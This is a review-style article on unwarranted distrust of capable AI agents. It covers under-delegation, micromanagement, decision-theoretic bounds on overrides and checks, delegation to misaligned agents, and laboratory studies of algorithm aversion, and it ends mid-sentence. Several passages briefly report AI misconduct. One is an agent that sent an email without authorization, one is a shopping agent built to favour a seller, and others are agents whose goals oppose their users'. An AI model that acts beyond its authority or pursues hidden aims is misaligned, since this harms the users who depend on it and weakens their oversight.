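# Unwarranted distrust of capable AI agents: under-delegation, micromanagement and their costs

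## What it means to distrust a capable agent without good reason

Unwarranted distrust of an automated agent is the belief that it makes more errors, or is more biased, than the evidence supports. An agent here means any automated system that does all or part of a task, from a model that forecasts sales to an AI system that plans a job and acts through software tools. Agents do make mistakes, and it is sensible to watch for them, but people also reject good work from agents, keep tasks that an agent would do better, or hand over a task and then correct every step. Psychologists and engineers have studied this behaviour since at least the 1990s, alongside the opposite error of trusting machines too much.

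People can make a capable agent's work worse by interfering with it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant for everyday tasks, built on a large language model. One task was to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning, then cancel Thursday's and set it for 8 in the evening instead. The assistant wrote a correct plan and turned each step into a command. Without intervention, it got the task right 95% of the time. Another group could rewrite the plan, and then had to approve, correct or replace each command. In that group only 82% of the alarms came out right, partly because some people edited a correct plan into a worse one. Judging by the payments, the work was also slower. The researchers had expected the six-task study to take thirty minutes, and they paid this group for an extra ten.

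He and colleagues tried four arrangements on all six tasks. The share of correct results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Agent alone | User approves each step | User edits the plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Two currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

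For the currency trades, the agent's plan put two transactions into a step that allowed only one, so the job always failed unless someone edited the plan. For the trip, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request, and some people who checked that step caught the error. Averaged over the six tasks, the four arrangements did not differ significantly.

The alarm result is evidence about interference more than about distrust. The researchers, not the participants' own doubts, determined who could interfere, and at least 94% of the participants who could not edit the alarm plan said they trusted it. The agent also ran in a simulated environment on GPT-3.5, an early model by the standards of 2026. The case does establish that a person can make a good agent's work worse by taking part in it.

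### Trust, reliance and delegation

The vocabulary for such cases comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the use of automation as a person's voluntary decision to switch it on or off, and distinguished this from misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation so much that people stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who must work alongside it.

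Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the real event is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, and an alarm catches nearly every fault but also sounds falsely in one of every 100 fault-free hours. The crew will hear about ten false alarms for each real one. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm may be making a grave mistake, but its distrust is based on fact. Disuse alone does not prove that the distrust behind it was unreasonable.

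Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguished trust from reliance. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's output or letting it act. Trust and reliance often don't match. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, one participant relied on an agent with very little trust in it, and admitted to approving its requests without much thought when in a rush to deliver.

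More recent research uses the terms under-reliance and over-reliance in place of disuse and misuse. Under-reliance means rejecting an agent's output when accepting it would have given a better result, and over-reliance means accepting an output when rejecting it would have been better. Suppose a shop manager's forecasting system recommends 250 umbrellas, but she orders 400 and sells 240. Her order was an override, because she replaced the agent's output with her own, and it was also under-reliance.

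Now suppose the manager never opens the forecasting system. She sees no output to reject, so a study that counts rejected advice will miss her. Her error is under-delegation, which means keeping a task that the agent would have done better or at lower total cost. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured both delegation and the use of advice in a trivia tournament. On some questions, human teams decided in advance whether an AI teammate could answer on its own or would be muted. On others, they saw its suggestion before choosing their answer. Muted agents still made suggestions on the second kind of question, so a team could mute an agent it thought too hasty to act alone and still use its knowledge.

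With "all costs counted", either delegating a task or keeping it can be the better choice. He and colleagues point out that controlling an agent can take more effort than doing a simple task oneself, so a person who sets her own alarm for that reason has made no mistake. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that it can make sense to rely on an AI system that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. Delegation also transfers more than labour. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition, and a manager who must answer for the umbrellas has reasons to hesitate that are unrelated to the quality of the forecast.

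Micromanagement begins after a task is handed over, when a person checks, approves or corrects the agent's steps more often than the gain in quality justifies. The same acts can be useful on another task. Approving each step lowered the success rate for the alarm and raised it for the trip to Japan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four kinds of oversight among software developers, who set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent, watch it as it works, and review the result afterwards. None of these is micromanagement in itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reviews several systems that performed better with a person steering than when they ran alone. Whether one more check is worth making depends on how much time and effort it takes and how often it finds an error that the person can fix.

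Constant checking does not always come from doubt. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), practitioners often have to choose between letting an agent run to the end of a long task and approving every step, so someone with moderate doubts has no option in between. A practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* thought that following an agent too closely defeats its purpose and turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". That was a complaint about the workload, whatever had caused it.

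### When doubt is unwarranted

Under-reliance means rejecting an agent's output when it was correct, so anyone who knows the right answer can count it. Unwarranted doubt is a belief about the agent, and the outcome of a single case cannot show whether that belief is justified. If an agent gets 95 alarms in 100 right, a user who overrules it at random will sometimes catch one of the five failures, but only by luck. A user who accepts one of the five has over-relied on that occasion, even though her good opinion of the agent was correct.

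Whether distrust is unwarranted depends on the agent's record on the task at hand and on the evidence of that record the user had. A new user who knows nothing about an excellent agent may do a task themselves for the first week and be worse off for it. This is under-delegation, but the doubt is reasonable, and the remedy is to inform them about the agent. Doubt is unwarranted when a user has seen the same agent succeed at the same task for months and still expects it to fail.

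F-16 fighters have an automatic system that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, report that people credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014. They also cite a study in which one pilot thought that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch such a system off. A pilot who did this today after one needless manoeuvre would be giving that manoeuvre more weight than the 13 rescues credited to the system.

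One mistake can nevertheless be informative. In the trivia tournament, an agent heard a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. An absurd answer given with such confidence does count against an agent's judgement of when to answer, even if muting it after one mistake looks hasty. Muting agents was a sound policy overall in the tournament. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points with muting than they would have by leaving their agents active.

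Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the agent does the task at hand. Lee and See described three ways trust can match or fail to match an agent's ability. Calibration, in their narrower sense, is how closely the level of trust matches the agent's ability. Trust above that ability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how much trust changes when ability changes. Specificity is about whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment or to the system as a whole.

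The assistant experiment shows why the level of trust alone is not enough. Among people who saw the plans but could not edit them, 81% to 97% trusted each of the three sound plans, and 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Trust hardly varied between plans, so it was about right for the alarm and far too high for the currency trades. This is poor resolution, and in this experiment it produced too much trust far more often than too little. Specificity over time also matters because developers replace their models often. A person who judges a current agent by one she tried two years ago is using evidence about a different system.

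### What the doubt is about

A user may doubt what an agent knows, including whether it has the facts, has read the right documents or can do the calculation. The National Academies observe that people may distrust a well-performing AI system because it acts on a wider range of information than they have. For example, a dispatcher who has not heard that a bridge is closed will think a routing agent is wrong to send a lorry the long way round when her screen shows a clear road.

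A user may also suspect that an agent is biased, meaning that its errors tend to go in one direction, such as against a group of job applicants or towards one company's products. A good overall record does not rule this out, because an agent can be right 95% of the time and still make nearly all its errors about the same group. The relevant evidence is how the agent's error rate for each group compares with that of the people who would otherwise decide, since they have biases too. The suspicion becomes unwarranted if it persists when this comparison is available and favours the agent.

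Distrust can also concern whether the agent will stay within its instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation failures as departures from the conduct the user expected of the agent when handing over the task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, the agent sent an email without authorization, and nearly all the students regretted delegating the task. A student might find nothing wrong with the wording of such an email and still insist on approving every action the next time.

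This third worry, about authority, is often reasonable. It falls outside unwarranted doubt as defined at the start, which covers only beliefs about errors and bias. But it produces the same visible behaviour, so a researcher who counts approvals and overrides will count it too. One way to tell the worries apart is to ask what would relieve them. Better evidence of accuracy should reassure someone who doubts the agent's knowledge, and a comparison of error rates should reassure someone who suspects bias. The student with the email needs a control that stops the agent from sending it without permission.

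### Human alone, agent alone, team

To find out whether people lose anything by limiting their reliance on an agent, a study must measure how well the human does alone, how well the agent does alone, and how well the two do together. The agent's own score matters because a team can do better than the human alone but still worse than the agent alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of more than 100 experiments that allow a comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In one of them, described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the task was to detect fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time and the AI system alone 73%. People who had the system's help were right 69% of the time, 4 points below the system alone.

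When a person checks an agent's outputs, the team's score is the agent's score, minus the correct outputs she wrongly overrules, plus the errors she corrects. In an invented example, an agent judges 73 of 100 reviews correctly. The person wrongly overrules 14 of those 73 and corrects 10 of the 27 errors, so the team gets 73 − 14 + 10 = 69 right, four fewer than the agent alone. The team still does better than she would alone, because she accepts most of the agent's better answers.

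The same invented team commits 14 acts of under-reliance and 17 of over-reliance, since it lets the other 17 errors through. These counts can't be worked out from the three percentages alone, because a person who spoiled four correct outputs and repaired none would also produce 69%. So a team that does worse than its agent has chosen badly when to overrule it, but finding out how often it rejected good outputs requires a record of what the person thought beforehand, what the agent produced, and what the person finally chose in each case.

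Across all their experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did worse than the better of the human and the agent, by 0.23 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two brought gains where humans were better than the AI system and losses where the system was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, puts the average shortfall at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The two ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the gap has grown.

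A team that outperforms both of its members has achieved complementarity. This requires the human and the agent to fail on different cases, so that each can correct the other's errors, and the person must be able to tell which cases each gets wrong. The trivia teams achieved it on questions written to expose different weaknesses in people and machines. Even so, Gor and colleagues found that the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI suggestion, while wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7%.

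The three baselines also help separate this kind of loss from algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. Without scores for both the human and the algorithm, we can't tell whether a preference for the human is mistaken, and it may be correct. The alarm experiment has no baseline for people working alone, because every participant worked with the agent. It shows that people made the agent's work worse, but not whether they would have done better by setting the alarm themselves.

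## When holding back is a mistake: the decision theory

Decision theory compares choices by their expected results, given how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. It shows that some ways of overruling an agent must make results worse, whatever the person's reasons. It also shows when a person is right to make a decision themselves, even though the agent is better informed.

### How many overrides are too many

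Suppose an agent sorts 100 insurance claims into genuine and fraudulent, and gets 8 wrong. A claims officer then reverses 20 of its answers. Even if she corrects all 8 errors, her other 12 reversals turn right answers into wrong ones, so the batch ends up with at least 12 errors instead of 8.

If an agent has an error rate of e and a person overrides it at a higher rate r, the final error rate is at least r − e, which is larger than e whenever r is more than twice e. So if an agent errs 8% of the time, overriding it more than 16% of the time must lower accuracy. This is true however skilled the person is, so people can spot a problem from the recorded override rate before anyone has graded the individual overrides.

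Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, formalised this link between how often people follow an AI system and how good their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a worked case. If a system is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they reject. If they follow it 90% of the time, the range shrinks to between 56.7% and 76.7%. (The paper prints a wider range for the 90% case, but that range does not follow from its own definitions.)

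Most people will fall between the extremes. If the claims officer catches 5 of the 8 errors with her 20 reversals, the batch ends with 18 errors, compared with about 25 if she picks the 20 at random. Schoeffer et al. point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that people who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones can expect to do better by following the system more often, assuming it does better than a coin toss.

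*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by relying on AI too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell which cases call for reliance. The benchmark is a rational person facing the same task. Suppose the claim files held enough evidence to identify all 8 errors. The officer who ended with 18 errors lost 12 of them by overriding too often, because even if her 20 overrides had corrected all 8 errors, the other 12 would have been mistakes. She lost the other 6 by choosing the wrong cases. Persuading her to override less would reduce the first loss, but she needs better evidence about each claim to reduce the second.

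On a yes-or-no question, reversing a wrong answer makes it right, so overrides improve accuracy only among cases where the agent is wrong more than half the time. Even an agent that is right 92% of the time overall may have such cases, and the officer might recognise one from a document the agent never received.

This rule treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. Suppose all 8 errors are frauds that the agent passed as genuine, and that paying a fraudulent claim costs ten times as much as investigating an honest one. If the officer reverses 20 answers and catches all 8 frauds, she raises the number of errors from 8 to 12 but cuts their cost from 80 units to 12. With these costs, she should overrule a "genuine" verdict whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 11. A high override rate proves that accuracy fell, but overriding was a mistake only if accuracy was the goal. If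 the costs are known in advance, it may be easier to make the agent flag more claims than to have a person reverse its answers.

With more than two possible answers, an override can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose an agent chooses among five diagnoses and is wrong 60% of the time on some group of cases. If a doctor's alternative is right in only 25% of those cases, the doctor should still keep the agent's answer, which is right in 40%. For overriding to improve accuracy, the agent must still be wrong more than half the time, but the doctor's answer must also be right more often than the agent's. The bound on override rates still applies, though its best case is harder to reach.

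The bound fails when several answers are acceptable. A traveller who swaps one good hotel for another has overridden the agent without making an error. The bound also fails for numerical forecasts, where a small adjustment may bring an estimate closer to the truth without making it exactly right.

### When a check pays for itself

A person who reviews an agent's work spends time on it whether or not she changes anything. A check is worth making when

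chance of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an uncaught error > cost of the check + expected harm from wrong corrections.

Suppose an agent prepares payments and makes an error in 2% of them. A reviewer catches half the errors, and each check costs 6 dollars of her time. If an uncaught error costs 200 dollars, the expected benefit of a check is 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2 dollars, so each check loses 4 dollars on average. If an uncaught error costs 1,000 dollars, the expected benefit is 10 dollars and each check saves 4 dollars on average. Checking breaks even when an uncaught error costs 600 dollars, assuming the reviewer never "corrects" a payment that was already right.

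Wrong corrections can reverse the result. If the reviewer also spoils one in every 200 correct payments, at the same cost of 1,000 dollars, she causes an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.90 dollars per check. The total cost is then 10.90 dollars, slightly more than the benefit. In the experiment with the weekday alarm, some people did edit a correct plan into a worse one.

The average error rate can also mislead. Suppose the 10% of payments that go to new suppliers contain 60% of the errors and have an error rate of 12%. Checking one of them saves 12 dollars on average, even when an uncaught error costs only 200 dollars. Checking any other payment saves about 90 cents. A reviewer therefore loses money by micromanaging every payment, and also by checking none.

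The inequality leaves out what the reviewer learns from checking. With a new agent, she does not know that the error rate is 2%, and she can find out only by checking its work. About 150 thorough checks in a row without an error would give her 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. Losing 4 dollars on each of these checks may make sense if they let her stop checking thousands of later payments. This reason for checking weakens as the record grows, unless the agent or the work changes.

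### A biased agent can still be the better choice

A standard measure of the quality of numerical estimates is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between estimate and truth. It equals the squared bias plus the variance. The bias is the average error. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely the errors scatter around that average.

Suppose an agent estimates delivery times. Its estimates are 5 minutes too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, so its mean squared error is 25 + 25 = 50. A dispatcher has no bias, but her errors have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so her mean squared error is 100. A manager who rejected the agent for its bias and used the dispatcher instead would double the mean squared error. Subtracting 5 minutes from each of the agent's estimates would remove the bias and reduce its mean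 squared error to 25.

He must know the bias to make this correction. If he subtracts the error he saw on a single delivery, the expected score is 50, no better than before, because one error is mostly noise. If he subtracts the average error of 25 deliveries, the expected score is 26. These figures assume that the bias stays the same across deliveries.

An average can also hide a bias that affects only some people. Suppose the agent's estimates are 10 minutes too high in district A and right on average in district B, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes in each. If the districts receive equal numbers of deliveries, the overall bias is still 5 minutes, but the mean squared errors are very different:

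| Who estimates | District A | District B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent, uncorrected | 125 | 25 | 75 |
| Agent, minus 5 minutes everywhere | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Agent, minus 10 minutes in district A only | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The uncorrected agent beats the dispatcher on average, but people in district A would be better off with the dispatcher. Subtracting 5 minutes everywhere helps them but doubles the error in district B. Only a separate correction for district A solves the problem, and this requires records for each district. In hiring or lending, the law may also restrict corrections that treat groups differently. Mean squared error does not measure whether a gain for one group justifies a loss for another, so a person may reasonably prefer a less accurate judge whose errors are spread more evenly across groups.

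Past errors are a poor guide to a bias that someone has built in on purpose. A shopping agent, for example, might favour one seller only on expensive purchases. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, April 2026 draft) studies a designer who lets an AI system decide whom to treat without knowing whether it shares her objective or opposes it. She can limit how many people it treats and how informative its inputs are. Fudenberg and Liang find that if nothing limits how likely treatment is to succeed, any improvement in the best case requires an equal loss in the worst case. In that case, a designer who cares about the average result should delegate only if she thinks the system is more likely to share her objective than to oppose it.

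### Overrating oneself

A person can under-delegate without doubting the agent. In the early 1990s the engineering psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators rely on an automatic controller when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual control, and do the work by hand when the reverse is true.

Suppose a support worker knows that an agent answers 80% of customers' questions correctly. She answers 70% correctly herself but believes she gets 85% right, so she keeps the work, and customers receive ten more wrong answers per hundred than if she delegated it. More evidence about the agent won't change her mind, because she already knows its accuracy and believes her own is higher. She needs to see her own results. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a worker who gets 90% right but believes she gets 75% will hand her work to an agent that does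 it worse.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how self-confidence and beliefs about an assistant affect delegation. They gave 240 people a simulated assistant for 30 trials each. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. On each trial, people either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw both the assistant's answer and the correct one. In theory, overrating oneself is enough to produce under-delegation, but in this experiment people's beliefs about the assistant's accuracy were the main influence on delegation. The paper's abstract reports that self-confidence had a separate effect once beliefs were held constant, but its introduction reports no such effect.

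Biswas and colleagues also found that people revised their beliefs in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, required. Suppose someone starts by giving the assistant a 50% chance of being right, as firmly as if she had seen two successes and two failures, and then sees it get 9 answers out of 10 right. Bayes' rule would raise her estimate to 79%, but half that increase takes it only to 64%. If she rates her own accuracy at 70%, she keeps the task even though the evidence favours delegating it.

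Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People whose opinion of the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard. This seems too strict, because a system's performance on one task can be some evidence about its performance on another. Still, once a user has seen an agent do well with pictures, its failures at grammar give her little reason to doubt its work with pictures.

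Comparing trust with self-confidence leaves out effort, stakes and responsibility, and some people prefer to keep control even when they expect a worse result. Unlike many workers, the participants also saw the assistant's answer and the correct answer to questions they had kept for themselves. A worker who never delegates and never sees what the agent would have done has no way to discover that she has misjudged the agent.

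### Supervision and initiative

The calculations so far take the agent's ability as fixed. Supervision can change how hard human subordinates try. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information. A manager who approves a proposal because she knows too little to judge it has formal authority, but the subordinate who wrote it has real authority.

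In their model, a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, and the manager loses some control. In an invented example, a subordinate can look for a good project, which takes effort he values at 400 dollars, and he gains the equivalent of 1,000 dollars if the firm adopts it. His manager also looks for projects, and she chooses her own whenever she finds one. If she finds one 40% of the time, his work matters in the other 60% of cases, so it is worth 600 dollars to him on average and he does it. If she looks harder and finds one 70% of the time, his work is worth only 300 dollars on average, and he stops.

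The firm used to have a project every time, and now it has one 70% of the time. Suppose the manager values his projects at 80% of her own. When she supervised less, she could expect 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 of the value of her ideal project. Now she can expect 0.70 and does more work. If she valued his projects at only 40% of her own, the lighter supervision would have given her 0.64, and she would have been right to look harder.

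This loss of initiative does not carry over directly to software. An agent has no career to advance, and there is no general reason to expect it to work less thoroughly because a user may overrule it, although training could produce such a pattern. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) explains that in the economic theory, the subordinate arrives with goals that differ from the manager's, whereas the designers of an AI system have to give it goals. But the paper also argues that successful delegation requires giving the agent enough discretion, so close supervision can still do harm. An agent that must wait for approval at every step can't follow up an unexpected result while its user is asleep, even if it would have done so well.

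The part of the theory about information applies more fully to AI agents. A user who approves commands she doesn't understand has formal authority over the agent, but her approval delays the work without giving her control. Aghion and Tirole list overload as one thing that shifts real authority to subordinates, and a user with hundreds of approval requests is overloaded in the same way. The loss of initiative may also affect the people around the agent. If a manager routinely replaces a forecasting system's output, the analysts who maintain the system have less reason to improve it.

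### Delegating to an imperfectly aligned agent

An agent may have good information and still pursue something other than what its user wants. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) models a person who can decide for herself or leave the decision to an agent with private information. If that information stays the same, greater misalignment never increases her gain from delegating, and it may lead her to stop. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an agent's other advantages make up for its misalignment.

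In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she always opens it and averages 2 points. Bob learns one of the two amounts that are not in the box. If he shared her values, his decisions would earn her 2.33 points on average. But Bob values every payoff either 4 points more than she does or 3 points less, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a box that he should leave shut for her sake, or leaves shut one that he should open. When he decides, Alice averages 1.92 points, slightly less than she would get alone, so she is right to keep the decision even though Bob knows more than she does.

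An agent's reach, meaning the range of options available to it, can instead favor delegation. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to those three and two better ones. If each faces a random box from those available to them, Alice averages 0.67 points and Bob 1.90. Even if Bob kept a fee of 1 point each time, Alice would do better by delegating. Greater reach can also be dangerous, because it may give an agent access to much worse options.

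Herrmann and colleagues contrast these limited cases with universal delegation, in which a person would let the agent make any decision. Earlier work by Dorst and colleagues showed that, even with shared values, this requires "total trust". If she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must also expect it to be at least t. When values may differ, the requirement is stronger. Once she knows the agent's beliefs and goals, she must agree with it about which of any two options is better. If they disagreed about even one pair, she would want to make the decision herself when those were the only two options.

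This is a good reason to deny an agent unlimited authority, but a poor reason to deny it a particular task. Suppose a person has no idea whether it will rain and consults an agent that forecasts either a 60% or a 40% chance. She is sure that it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% forecast. She would do at least as well by letting the agent handle any simple bet on rain, even though its caution would sometimes make it refuse a bet she would have taken.

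The theorems assume that both sides hold consistent probabilities and maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions rarely hold in practice, and that AI systems may have inconsistent preferences. To apply the method, a person also needs to judge what problems the agent is likely to meet, which is difficult for a general-purpose agent.

One way to learn whether to delegate is to delegate some tasks and compare the results. Herrmann and colleagues simulated this with an algorithm that favours options with good results but also tries options it has tested less. It settled on the better choice when payoffs did not vary much. This approach suits repeated tasks where a few failures do little harm, but not a single decision with very high stakes.

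### Spending limited review time

Most users have options between keeping a task and handing it over completely. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) models how much review an agent needs to reach a given standard. Reviewing an output raises its chance of being right by the agent's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent is right 55% of the time, its reviewer catches 65% of its errors, and the user needs 80% of outputs to be right. The reviewer must then check at least 85% of them. Checking every output would raise the success rate to only about 84%, so a user who needs 90% has to find a better agent or reviewer. On this calculation, an agent that meets the standard by itself needs no review.

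Review can also make it harder to judge the agent. In another of Azevedo's examples, an agent is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final outputs are right. A manager who records only the final outputs may greatly overestimate the agent. The same records can also sustain unwarranted doubt, because the manager can't tell from them whether the agent would have reached 90% without review. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction.

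Azevedo derives a rule for allocating supervision that gives the most to tasks the agent gets right about 75% of the time. Checks on very reliable work seldom find errors, and very unreliable work needs too much repair. The 75% figure should not serve as a general target, because it depends on how the model measures cost, including an assumption that doubling the supervision of a task quadruples its cost. The model also leaves out wrong corrections and assumes that checks catch a fixed share of errors. Azevedo tested it mainly on simulations built from the same assumptions.

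The assumption of a fixed catch rate is especially doubtful when the reviewer is tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five of a coding agent's actions each day with one that sends five hundred. If ten of the five hundred are dangerous and the first system's five include four of them, an alert reviewer might stop all four. A reviewer who had to check all five hundred and caught only 30% of the dangerous ones would stop three. The paper argues that the safest number of requests can therefore be well below the maximum. This argument is based on modelling with real scored data, without tests of human reviewers, so it does not establish at what point people tire.

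The timing of a check also matters when an agent does a long task. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models a job with many stages, only some of which a person can review. At each review, she can revise the work so far and give feedback that guides the remaining stages. Correcting a document's outline early can therefore improve every later chapter, while making the same correction at the end may require rewriting them.

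*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tested a method for directing human checks to the tasks where they most improve the estimates. The method identifies these tasks as the checks come in. On synthetic data, it matched the accuracy of evenly spread checks with up to 22.7% fewer checks. In a real survey with 68 tasks and over 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%.

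## Laboratory experiments on taking an agent's advice

Laboratory experiments let researchers find out how accurate a person and an agent each were and what the person knew about both, which they can rarely do at a workplace. Researchers give many people the same task, vary what each group knows, and compare their answers with the correct ones. In most of these experiments, the agent is a simple statistical model or detection aid that can give advice but can't act on it.

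Psychologists took up the subject because simple models often predict better than people do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. People who choose the human forecaster anyway will often get worse predictions.

### Early experiments with a detection aid

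Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, ran three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University. The students judged whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own verdict. Students tended to rely on themselves even after the researchers told them the aid was more accurate. They rated automated aids above human ones, but in practice they were more likely to underuse the automated aid. The researchers suggested that people expect automation to be perfect, so its mistakes stand out more than a person's.

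*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies of how people respond to an aid's mistakes. Students trusted the aid at first. Once they had seen it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers explained why it might go wrong. The explanation made students rely on the aid more even when this wasn't warranted, so explaining errors can reduce unwarranted distrust in some users but cause over-reliance in others.

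### Watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether seeing errors makes people reject a superior model. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They predicted how successful each student had been, as a percentile among classmates, from the student's test score, work experience and other application details. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

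The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. Another made 15 predictions and saw the true results. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then had to choose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own in the next ten rounds, earning a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

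The model predicted the results better than the participants did, though not very accurately. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' own. Betting on the model earned $1.78 on average, and betting on oneself earned $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them.

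Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 people. In two of them, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as a model's, yet seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it. The same happened in another study, where people chose between the model and a stranger's predictions. But seeing a human forecaster make mistakes did not significantly reduce the number who chose the human.

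The size of the effect varied. The correlation between having seen both forecasters and betting against the model, calculated from the published test statistics, was 0.38 in the first admissions study but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies, where the model's lead was much larger. This suggests that people take a model's advantage into account, although the airline studies also differed in other ways, such as taking place online.

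Some of the people who bet on themselves also had evidence for that choice. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters, and 610 of them saw the model do better. In the first study, the sample sizes imply that 29 of the 90 people in this group had not seen the model do better. Betting on themselves was still the worse choice on average, but the 15 noisy results they had seen gave them no reason to think so.

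After placing their bets, people in the first study estimated how often the model's predictions and their own fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. The average bonuses show what the real rates were:

| What people had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 47% | 37% |
| Their own predictions | 48% | 27% |
| The model's predictions | 28% | 33% |
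| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

Every group greatly overestimated both forecasters. Seeing the model make mistakes brought people's opinion of it closer to the truth, so by this measure they did not doubt it too much. But people who saw only the model's mistakes still overestimated themselves, so they wrongly ranked themselves above the model. A manager who receives reports of an agent's errors but never has her own decisions scored is in the same position.

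Beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain the bets, however. People who had seen both forecasters still rated the model a little higher than the human on average, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Most people who had equal confidence in the two chose the human. People also gave their ratings after betting, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choice.

In the larger airline study, people doubted the model too much on one measure. Those who had seen both forecasters thought the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average, when it missed by about 4.4. They put their own average miss at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right, so they still rated the model as more accurate than themselves.

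In every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked about both the model and the human, people thought the model was more likely to be exactly right. The hope for a perfect forecast that only a human could produce therefore does not explain why people reject a model. In the larger airline study, among people who expected more perfect predictions from the model than from themselves, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

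Participants thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That may justify giving a person another chance in ordinary life, but it was a poor reason to do so in the admissions studies, because nobody received feedback during the ten predictions that counted.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. In their basic design, a participant makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate. The measure is

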